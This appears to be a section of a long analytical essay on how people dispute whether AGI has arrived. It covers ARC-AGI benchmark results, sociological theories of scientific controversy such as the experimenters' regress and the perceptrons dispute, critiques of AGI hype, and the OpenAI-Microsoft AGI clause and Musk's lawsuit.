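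Pfister and Jud report that the best competition score rose from 21% in 2020 to 30% by 2023 and 53.5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a similar set of 100 puzzles, but it used far more computing power than the competitions allowed, at an estimated cost of $3,460 a puzzle.

Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough", but also wrote that the benchmark "is not an acid test for AGI" and proposed a new version. The timing looks less suspicious given that the organisers' report on the 2024 competition, published about two weeks before o3's result, had already said that brute-force search could solve about half of the secret puzzles and that a second version was on its way.

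When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, leading AI systems scored in single digits. Human test-takers averaged about 60%, and at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. A critic who demanded 95% from a machine would therefore be asking for more than the average person achieved. Within a year the best systems had overtaken that average, and a third version followed, on which Astra did so well.

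When he discussed o3, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This rule gives his series of harder and harder tests a stopping point, although the series can look like a refusal ever to be satisfied. He stated the rule before the second and third versions of his ARC-AGI test appeared, so others can fairly hold him to it. The rule's weakness is that people can show only that they have stopped finding such tasks, not that none exist.

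Pfister and Jud objected to o3 on other grounds. They say it succeeded by trying enormous numbers of combinations of simple operations, which works because the puzzles let a solver check a possible rule against the example pairs before answering. Most real problems don't allow this. A doctor, for example, can't try every treatment on a patient and keep the one that works. The puzzles also come already framed, and framing a problem is often the hard part in ordinary life.

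They published this objection in January 2025, after the result, but it doesn't depend on the result because it concerns the structure of the puzzles and would apply to any solver. People also guess a rule and check it, so a machine's use of trial and error matters only if the machine can do nothing else. By their account, systems like o3 should do badly when they can't test their answers or have to frame the problem themselves. Astra's performance in unfamiliar environments without instructions answers part of that objection, at least for Astra.

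### Declaring victory early

Believers can set the standard too low. In a 1958 paper, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell announced that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". They also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Davis recalls AI researchers of the 1970s describing "in loving detail" programs that had never existed or had run on only two examples.

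In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing a third of the judges that it was human. The organisers had taken their pass mark of 30% from a forecast by Turing. The program also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and gaps in knowledge.

If a pass mark seems too low, one useful check is whether a plainly unintelligent program would also pass. Among the online participants in Jones and Bergen's 2025 test, ELIZA convinced judges it was human in 27% of its games, so a 30% pass mark barely excludes it.

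Vague claims avoid the problem because they set no standard. Pfister and Jud quote the Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and note that Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI. Nobody said how badly GPT-4 would have to perform to show no sparks, so its many failures could not count against the claim. Likewise, when a critic says only that a machine lacks "real understanding", the machine's successes cannot count against the criticism.

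### What the anecdotes leave out

Much of the impression that the same people repeatedly went back on their word comes from how writers choose their examples. Hofstadter's chess prediction is famous because it was vivid and wrong. Davis remembered thinking it far-fetched even in 1979, though he admitted that hindsight might be deceiving him. Experts who shared his opinion had no need to revise their views when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

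Suppose that in 1979, 30 out of 100 experts thought championship chess required general intelligence and 70 did not. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the 70 would still hold the same view. A journalist who quoted one of the 30 from 1979 and one of the 70 from 1997 would seem to show the AI effect, even though neither person had changed their mind. Hofstadter is a better example than most because his views are on record from both before and after the victory.

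Cases in which critics kept their word are also missing, because a critic who admits that a machine is intelligent ends the argument and leaves little to write about. Tesler and Brooks worked in computing, and McCorduck wrote a history of AI, so they had more chances to notice successes that others had dismissed than promises the field had failed to keep. Sceptics collect those promises, and can write a book of forecasts like Simon and Newell's without mentioning the ones that came true.

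Researchers could run a fairer study, similar to Tetlock's work on political experts, by collecting dated criteria from many people, including believers, and asking the same people again after each milestone. This would be easier for AGI than it was for chess because many people have published definitions since 2023. The researchers would need to count how often doubters drop a test that a machine has passed, and how often believers drop one that it has failed.

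## How sociologists explain disputes over tests and definitions

Since the 1970s, sociologists of science have studied how whole research communities, rather than individuals, come to trust one test and dismiss another. They often interview scientists in the middle of a dispute. They developed their main ideas through case studies of gravitational waves, bicycles and nuclear missiles, but one of them also applied such ideas to an early dispute over neural networks, which resembles the dispute about AGI in several ways.

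### The experimenters' regress

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, very weak ripples from violent events such as black hole collisions. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them. The sociologist Harry Collins studied what happened next in *Changing Order* (1985), which Feiten summarises in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. Weber's detector was a large aluminium bar, shielded from ordinary vibrations, with crystals that turned any movement of the bar into an electrical signal. It recorded about seven peaks a day. That was suspiciously many, because a universe producing so much radiation would soon burn itself up.

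Six other experiments failed to find the gravitational waves that Weber had reported, but Weber criticised all six, and his own critics criticised five. Building such a detector takes skill that written instructions can't fully convey, so a negative result could mean that there were no waves or that the detector was bad. Scientists normally check whether an apparatus works by seeing whether it gives the right result. Here they needed a working detector to find out whether the waves were there, but they couldn't tell whether a detector worked without already knowing the answer. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

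The physicists Collins interviewed fell back on other grounds for trusting an experiment, including the experimenter's honesty, the university's prestige and even nationality. They also tried calibration. Some of Weber's critics sent electrostatic pulses into their bars and eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. Their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his. But a pulse at one end of a bar differs from a gravitational wave acting on the whole bar, and *Paper 3* argues that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the comparison. In Collins's account, calibration worked because it limited what Weber could argue.

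Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 nobody but Weber believed he had seen gravitational waves, and that Weber never changed his mind before he died in 2000. The dispute had reached closure even though he was not persuaded.

Collins's critics think the physicists had better reasons than this suggests. The title of Franklin (1999), *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress*, reflects this view, and Zuppone argues in a doctoral thesis that there are scientific grounds for resolving such controversies. Feiten adds that physicists' gossip about one another's laboratories doesn't show that they lacked scientific criteria. They did have some, as one of Weber's mistakes shows. He reported that his signals coincided with those of another laboratory, but the two had recorded the time in different time zones, so the matching signals were about four hours apart. Anyone can recognize this mistake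 without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. Collins has replied that he never called Weber's critics irrational or replication impossible. The criticisms do not refute his more modest claim that experiments alone did not force everyone to the same conclusion.

### The same circle in a test for AGI

A benchmark for general intelligence can lead to the same regress:

1. A system scores 95%. Before anyone can conclude that it is AGI, they have to trust the benchmark.
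2. The obvious check is to run the benchmark on one machine that everyone agrees is generally intelligent and one that everyone agrees is not.
3. ELIZA would do for the unintelligent machine, but people don't agree on any machine that is generally intelligent.
4. They therefore judge the benchmark by the score. People who already think the system is general take the 95% as a sign that the benchmark works. People who don't think so conclude that it was too easy or that the answers had leaked.
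5. Someone proposes a second benchmark to check the first, and then has to show that the second one works.

When the score is low, it is believers who blame the test conditions and doubters who accept the result. The two sides could argue this way about GPT-6 Astra, which scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another. The better harness may correct a flaw in the test, or it may do part of the system's work. Which is true depends on whether a general intelligence should be able to manage without the harness.

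Benchmark makers often calibrate their tests on people, whose general intelligence nobody disputes. This assumes that a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person, much as Weber's critics assumed that a calibration pulse resembles a gravitational wave. A doubter can reject the assumption, often with good reason, but someone who accepts it before seeing the results gives up that argument, as Weber did. Agreeing on criteria in advance can therefore help end disputes even when the test is imperfect, though it may also commit people to a bad test.

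The regress doesn't affect every ability. Programmers can test a proof checker on thousands of proofs already known to be right or wrong, so they can trust its results on Astra's proofs without first deciding whether Astra is intelligent. The regress does affect generality, because deciding that a benchmark measures generality is part of deciding what generality is.

### Interpretive flexibility and closure

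In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Pinch and Bijker argued that sociologists could study machines in the same way as scientific findings. They used the term "interpretive flexibility" to mean that different groups can reasonably read the same result or machine differently. For example, athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle of the nineteenth century exciting, while many other people found it dangerous. Collins uses the same example in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), saying that the dangerous model is better than a safe one "if you want to show off".

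Pinch and Bijker described two ways such disagreements end. One is rhetorical closure, in which people come to see a problem as solved whether or not it has been. For example, the makers of one bicycle advertised it as almost absolutely safe. The other is redefining the problem. Inventors introduced the air tyre to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until bicycles with air tyres began to win races. The tyre then became popular as a solution to a different problem, how to go faster.

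Employers and mathematicians can likewise disagree about whether Astra is AGI because they want different things from it. When Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era", he attempted something like rhetorical closure by speaking as if the question were settled. Closure by redefinition would happen if people lost interest in AGI and argued about superintelligence instead. Neither kind of closure would show that anyone had been right about AGI.

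Some groups also have more power than others to make their interpretation prevail. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later discussion of Pinch and Bijker's approach, adds ideas from organisational sociology and political economy to explain such structural influences. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so its description of its product will probably reach more people than a psychologist's objection.

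### Concepts that invite dispute

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that people who use them properly will keep disagreeing about what they cover. His examples included art and democracy. Such a concept describes a valued achievement with several parts, which people can weigh differently, and the concept's meaning can change with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept. Gallie also required all sides to acknowledge a common model from which the concept descends, because otherwise they might be using the same word for different things.

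AGI meets several of the conditions for an essentially contested concept. People weigh breadth, autonomy, learning and economic usefulness differently, and researchers have dropped the requirement that AGI should be able to grease a car. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that any definition of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are desirable, so disagreements about AGI partly reflect different goals for society. They compare AGI to privacy, which scholars have also called essentially contested. Continuing disagreement about privacy can be useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

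The common model is less certain. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but some people define AGI by reference to the median adult, others to skilled professionals, and others to every human being. AGI is also a young technical term, and might simply lack an agreed definition. Astronomers had a similar problem with "planet" until the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition in 2006, and many people still resent that it excluded Pluto. No organisation has comparable authority over "AGI".

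Gallie thought arguments over such concepts were worthwhile even though no test could end them, because a person can have good reasons to change sides without proof that one side is right.

### Boundary work

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists distinguish science from other activities and what they gain by doing so, rather than trying to define the difference himself, as philosophers have long done. Scientists can win authority and career opportunities, deny these to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference.

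One of Gieryn's cases is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he emphasised that science was useful and relied on observation. When he compared it with engineering, he emphasised theory and the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. Both descriptions were reasonable, but which one he used depended on whom he was competing with.

The term "AGI" began partly as boundary work, since it set its users apart from colleagues who studied narrower problems. Critics now draw a different boundary, which puts the companies' claims outside science. AI Now, a research institute, called AGI "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere". Companies can answer that outsiders don't understand systems they haven't built. Mathematicians also draw boundaries around what counts as doing mathematics.

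People who choose a definition of AGI also choose who counts as an expert on it. Psychologists and philosophers should help judge AGI if it is about minds, but employers and economists know more if it is about paid work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that AI developers define intelligence on their own terms and neglect other disciplines, and they recommend giving those disciplines more say. This may be sensible, but it would also transfer authority from AI developers to other scholars. Boundary work can serve a profession's interests and still be correct, as when astronomers exclude astrologers.

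### How doubt varies with distance

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern he called the certainty trough. The people who built the guidance systems knew the weaknesses in the tests and were fairly uncertain how accurate the missiles would be. People who were committed to the missiles but did not build them were much more confident. Those who opposed the missiles, or favoured a rival such as the bomber, were the most doubtful. Uncertainty therefore fell and then rose with distance from the making of the technology.

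Collins makes a related claim in the Physics Today interview, that "distance lends enchantment". He says that the further people are from scientific work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks to them. Collins therefore expects distant critics to be confident, while MacKenzie describes them as uncertain. Both can be right, because a critic may doubt a company's test results and also feel sure that machines cannot think.

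For AGI, the trough should contain people such as investors and sales staff, who depend on the technology but rarely see it fail. An engineer who had watched Astra misinterpret its own experiment would be less certain. In YouGov's poll, heavy users of AI were more likely to say that it beats humans. This fits the trough if users count as committed outsiders, but it also fits the simpler explanation that users know more about what AI can do.

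MacKenzie sketched his curve without measurements, and it may not hold everywhere. Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, reported in 2005 that people who build models can become attached to them and overlook their faults. The same could happen at AI companies, where many engineers own shares and may have joined because they expected AGI. Distance is also hard to define for AGI, since someone who knows exactly how a model was trained may know little about human intelligence. A fair test would give engineers, sales staff, customers and people who refuse to use AI the same written definition and ask how likely it is that a named system meets it.

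### The perceptrons controversy

In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a doctoral thesis supervised by MacKenzie, Olazaran (1991) used documents, letters and interviews to study an earlier dispute about whether a kind of machine could be intelligent. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a researcher at Cornell, developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns. The best-known version connected a 20-by-20 grid of input points to 512 "association units", and these to eight output units. It learned by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections to the output units.

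The US Office of Naval Research paid for the project and publicised it in 1958. One newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", and Rosenblatt complained about the coverage. Supporters of symbolic AI, the rival approach of using explicit rules to manipulate symbols, thought he was exaggerating.

Symbolic AI researchers welcomed publicity too. The 1970 *Life* article that quoted Marvin Minsky's forecast of a machine able to read Shakespeare, which he denied making, was about a symbolic AI robot. Charles Rosen, who worked on the robot, thought the article contained a lot of rubbish but cheerfully told Olazaran that it had brought them "a lot of notoriety".

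In the early 1960s Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, set out to establish what perceptrons could not do. Money was one of their reasons, as Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines". Papert later admitted that there had also been some hostility behind the project. They published their results in the 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

The simplest example of what they proved has two inputs, each on or off. The output unit should fire if exactly one of them is on. It adds up the weights of the active inputs, *a* and *b*, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold, *t*. It would have to meet four conditions:

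- With neither input on, it must stay silent, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first on, it must fire, so *a* > *t*.
- With only the second on, it must fire, so *b* > *t*.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The two middle conditions imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

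This is the smallest case of parity, the problem of telling whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every input point. They also studied connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. To compute this, a perceptron needs a unit connected to a number of points that grows without limit as the grid gets larger. These results were serious because perceptrons were supposed to work by combining many small, local observations. Ordinary computer programs could solve both problems easily.

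An extra layer solves the two-input case. It contains a unit that fires only when both inputs are on and cancels their effect on the output. Neural network researchers already knew this, but they had no good method for training networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert proved very little about such networks. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons this way would be "sterile", and said someone should investigate whether they were right.

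Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and say whether it contains an odd number of dots. Block added that Minsky and Papert had treated a first step as the finished design. Bernard Widrow, who had built neural networks at Stanford, told Olazaran that the proofs were good mathematics but "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had been studying.

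Many people nevertheless took the book to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran argues that this reading resulted from the end of the controversy rather than causing it. Minsky and Papert's main arguments had circulated since the mid-1960s, and by 1969 most of their opponents had left the field. Widrow had moved to signal processing, and Rosen's group had turned to robotics after its money for neural networks ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons but couldn't get money for a large project, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

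Symbolic AI gained most from this reading. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency already supported it and could give a project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, while the Office of Naval Research typically gave around $40,000 or $50,000. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach, though competitors were scarce partly because they had lost their funding.

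In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers, and the controversy over perceptrons reopened. According to Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, the revival also led people to rewrite the official history. Triple Ampersand (2020) describes the gap between that history and the way specialists discussed the research. AGI disputes may leave a similar gap if people remember that a machine "passed" or "failed" a test but forget the conditions.

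Olazaran conducted his American interviews in 1989, when neural networks were popular again, so some people may have remembered being more confident than they were. Rosenblatt and Block had died, and Olazaran found little evidence of how Rosenblatt reacted to the book. The two former Navy officials he interviewed also gave practical reasons for the lack of funding. One said that Rosenblatt hadn't promised useful applications, and the other said that a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

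### Whether the facts still matter

A common objection to such studies is that they make the facts irrelevant, and some sociologists invite it. Olazaran, for example, writes that one side's technical superiority results from closure and therefore can't cause it. People in the middle of a dispute can't appeal to an outcome that nobody knows yet, but a machine's limits can affect the dispute before anyone has agreed on what they are. Rosenblatt's single-layer machines struggled with connectedness whatever anyone thought of them, and this was one reason people lost interest.

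Capability also helped reopen the controversy over neural networks. Their revival depended heavily on back-propagation, a training method that worked for networks Minsky and Papert's theorems didn't cover, rather than on disproving the theorems. However, social factors influenced how long the revival took. Olazaran found that some researchers had worked on back-propagation before 1986 but had met considerable resistance within AI.

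The dispute over gravitational waves is a similar case. The LIGO observatory first detected the waves in September 2015, using instruments far more sensitive than Weber's. The signal was much too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up, so the physicists of 1975 were right to reject his claim, even if some did so partly because of his reputation.

Collins doesn't think the facts are irrelevant either. In the Physics Today interview, he says that since 1980 he has treated relativism as a method. Following the rule of symmetry, the sociologist sets aside who was right to study how people decided. Collins also says that scientists' expertise deserves special weight, and that a society that treated everyone as equally expert would be "abhorrent".

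The facts limit which positions people can reasonably hold about AGI. Nobody can sensibly say that AI only repeats proofs it has seen, given Astra's results in mathematics, or that it does every job well, given Astra's failures at office work. Many positions remain between these two, and social factors have the most influence on which one a community adopts and when it stops arguing.

### Recent studies of how people talk about AGI

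Sociologists of expectations have also studied how promises about a technology attract money, talent and legitimacy, which make the promises more likely to come true. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced a related term, "sociotechnical imaginary", for a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions promote in public and expect technology to bring about. Neither idea implies that the promises are false. If OpenAI raised billions of dollars by promising AGI and then used the money to build it, the promise would have helped bring AGI about.

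*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI differ from ordinary hype because they concern the transformation of civilisation at some indefinite date, so hardly anyone can check them. The paper examines statements and documents from leading figures in AI and identifies nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that vagueness helps investors and companies by keeping their promises open-ended.

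Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, a forecast that is hard to hold anyone to. Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 includes a date and a probability, so anyone who kept a record of such forecasts could score them.

Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't explain how he chose the statements or count how many fit his account. He also places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May. More seriously, he calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". This assumes an answer to the question in dispute, so the study can't show whether people would believe in AGI without the hype. He counts both hopes and warnings as hype, so it is hard to say what a company could publish that he wouldn't count as hype.

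Events have also complicated the account. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as perpetually "just beyond reach", which keeps investors interested. In 2026 Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said AGI was already here, turning a promise about the future into a claim people can check now. Superintelligence could replace AGI as the distant goal, but if any new goal can fill that role, the theory is very hard to refute.

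Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, is more careful about its evidence. It compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about a thousand words, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about ten thousand, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that relates a text's wording to its author's position, and found four moves in both essays:

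- **Claiming to be an exception.** Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan.
- **Making AGI seem inevitable.** Altman presents an "Intelligence Age" as the successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
- **Admitting risks without changing the conclusion.** Altman says that the story will not be entirely positive, but that the upside is "tremendous".
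- **Making the company seem indispensable.** Neither essay discusses competitors or revenue, but both describe a future that requires what the companies build.

The two companies compete and have different attitudes to risk, so Barkett thinks the similarities come partly from the position they share. This is plausible, but two essays aren't enough to establish it. Barkett acknowledges that imitation or common market pressures may also have contributed, and that there is no comparable company to contrast them with. Barkett also doesn't address whether readers believed the essays. And since both essays are about what powerful AI will bring, we can learn little from them about why an executive would say that AGI has already arrived.

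The paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is a position paper, so it has no sample. Its sixteen authors, from universities, companies and research organisations, draw on earlier research to identify six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. These are the illusion of consensus, bad science, hidden value judgements, goals adopted through luck or incentives, the use of generality to postpone hard decisions, and the exclusion of other communities and disciplines. One of their examples of a badly chosen goal is that other researchers ignored neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken.

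They recommend replacing the goal of AGI with many specific goals. They concede that they can't rule out defining AGI better instead, but argue that the word has too much cultural baggage for a better definition to stop the hype. Their evidence shows that the traps exist in AI research. Showing that talk of AGI makes them worse would require comparing research that uses the term with similar research that doesn't.

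### Studying the sceptics in the same way

The first two of these studies examine people who promote AGI or warn about it. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes the sceptic Gary Marcus, who told the Senate that AGI was not close, but only as a contrast, without analysing what Marcus might gain by saying so. Olazaran's thesis is a better model for studying sceptics. He examined the funding worries and rhetoric of Minsky and Papert, the sceptics in the perceptrons controversy, as closely as Rosenblatt's, and found that they had an interest in the outcome as well as sound theorems.

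Researchers could look for Barkett's four moves in essays by people who deny that AGI has arrived. A sceptic might claim to be the only person unaffected by the excitement, or present disappointment as inevitable because earlier booms ended badly. Another might admit that a machine has proved a famous theorem but leave their conclusion unchanged, or say that AI lacks exactly what their own discipline studies. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to choose essays from both sides by the same rule and hide the writers' names from whoever analyses the essays.

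Collins would be a good subject for such a study. In the 2015 interview he said that computers were bad at speech because they "are not proper members of societies". This view follows from his theory that people acquire expertise by belonging to a community, and it also makes sociologists the experts on what machines lack. Language models have since become fluent without joining any community in Collins's sense. He could reply that fluency isn't understanding, but he would then have to say what machines will still be unable to do without social membership.

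## Contracts, bets and markets that depend on a definition of AGI

Unlike an argument about AGI, a contract or bet that depends on AGI eventually has to be settled, so the people who write it must decide beforehand what will count as AGI, or at least who will decide.

### The AGI clause

From 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft contained terms known as the AGI clause, whose basic effect was that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

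Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract reused the definition of AGI from OpenAI's 2018 charter, with a small change in wording. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter has "systems" where the contract has "system", so a company with a hundred specialised products, each better than people at one kind of job, might meet the charter's definition but not the contract's.

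Neither wording specifies how to measure "most" work. Suppose a system outperforms people at every job done at a computer, and those jobs employ 40% of workers but pay 60% of wages. The system is AGI if "most work" is measured by wages but not if it is measured by number of workers, and no test of the system could settle which measure to use.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Declaring AGI would have freed its technology from Microsoft's licence, to OpenAI's benefit and Microsoft's loss, so Microsoft's agreement would have been much stronger evidence of AGI than OpenAI's word. But OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's money and computers, so it had good reason not to declare AGI lightly.

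### A threshold of about $100 billion

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on a further agreement from 2023, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under this agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft and the other early backers their maximum allowed returns, about $100 billion in total.

The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit threshold as an addition to the definition based on work. If so, a chatbot would not have counted as AGI through profit alone, and the threshold could only have delayed the point at which a system counted as AGI. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

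The profit threshold makes some sense as a financial condition, though little as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI capped what its early investors could earn, and in 2023 the columnist Matt Levine joked about the company building a superintelligence, handing its investors a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye". Under the profit condition, OpenAI could not part with its investors until it could afford to pay them that return.

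The evidence for AGI would then have included a forecast of OpenAI's earnings, which depend on competitors as well as on the system's abilities. If a rival had given away an equally good system, OpenAI's system could have stopped counting as AGI, even though its abilities were the same.

Even so, Fortune reports that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration, and Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* discussed the possibility. The worry is puzzling, since OpenAI was far from $100 billion in profits. Perhaps Microsoft feared the legal fight that even an unjustified declaration would start.

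### The expert panel

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify it. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last until AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end once AGI was verified or in 2030, whichever came first. However, *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI.

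OpenAI still stood to gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft to lose, but by less than before. Microsoft now owned 27% of OpenAI, so for every dollar of revenue share that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose a dollar of income but its stake would gain roughly 27 cents in value. Microsoft had also just won the right to pursue AGI itself, which it had earlier agreed not to do, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). If it used OpenAI's technology for this, limits on computing power would apply until OpenAI declared AGI, so a declaration might have helped Microsoft in this respect.

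OpenAI had a strong reason to accept the panel. It needed Microsoft's consent to become a for-profit company, and would have lost up to $10 billion if it had not converted by the end of the year.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticized the companies for disclosing neither the panel's criteria nor its members, so outsiders did not know what evidence would have persuaded the panel. A panel can settle a contract without publishing its criteria, just as a jury can decide a trial without giving reasons. But a panel of economists might have reached a different verdict from a panel of psychologists, and the public would not have known whether they disagreed about what the system could do or about what "AGI" means.

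The Decoder also noted that leaders of both companies had recently called AGI a "pointless" or "nonsensical" term. They may well have meant it, but the term had been in their contract for seven years, so they still needed someone to decide whether AGI had been achieved.

### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". OpenAI could still declare AGI, subject to the panel, and the stakes for each company were the same as before. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, recalls that OpenAI had made a large deal with Amazon that month, so the companies presumably wanted to reassure people that Microsoft's position was safe. Outsiders can't have learned much about AGI from the statement, because the 2019 contract had not yet come out in court and the panel's criteria were still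 secret.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". This removed the condition, so neither a declaration of AGI nor evidence about it could change either company's rights under the contract.

OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early in return for a cap on its total payments and the freedom to sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive, but Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and it could count on OpenAI's payments until 2030. Foley quotes the analyst David Berry, who thought both companies benefited from being less locked in. But he thought Microsoft could now pick the best models, while OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud providers. Another analyst, Wes Miller, thought the change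 should help distract regulators who were worried about Microsoft locking customers in.

The exchange hints at what the companies privately expected. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion at the start of each of four years, and that verification of AGI would cancel whatever remained. If OpenAI put the chance of verification at 30% a year, it would expect to pay about $25 billion under the old terms. If Microsoft put it at 2%, it would expect to receive about $39 billion. OpenAI would then refuse to pay more than about $25 billion and Microsoft would refuse to take less than about $39 billion, so no fixed sum would satisfy both.

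OpenAI and Microsoft did reach a deal, so OpenAI may not have been much more confident than Microsoft that a panel would soon verify AGI. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI may have wanted access to other cloud providers enough to accept poor terms. When Greg Brockman said in September that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, his statement no longer affected what the company owed Microsoft.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

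Musk tried to use the clause against both companies. In his original complaint, filed in early 2024, he asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. His evidence included the paper in which Microsoft's researchers had called GPT-4 an early version of AGI. OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was AGI.

The usual interests were reversed in this case. Musk had started a rival AI company and stood to gain from a finding that AGI had arrived. OpenAI, the company best known for promising AGI, had reason to deny having built it because it relied on its partnership with Microsoft.

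No court decided who was right. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk refiled his case in federal court a few months later. The new case centred on a $38 million donation and whether OpenAI had broken the understandings behind it. Ruwitch (2026) reports that a win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay OpenAI's non-profit foundation up to $150 billion.

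On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, from the University of Western Australia, adds that such a verdict is about timing, not whether the complaint was right.

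The outcome is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that GPT-4 is AGI. But the allegation looks weak now that the contract's definition is public, because GPT-4 could not do most paid work without supervision, let alone better than people. It would have been stronger under a less demanding definition, such as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's.

### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have good reason to be careful with the word "AGI". In the United States, investors can sue if a registration statement, the document a company files before its shares go on sale, contains a false claim about an important fact.

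Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of "advanced AI". That phrase has no threshold, so nobody can accuse Anthropic of falsely claiming to have reached one.

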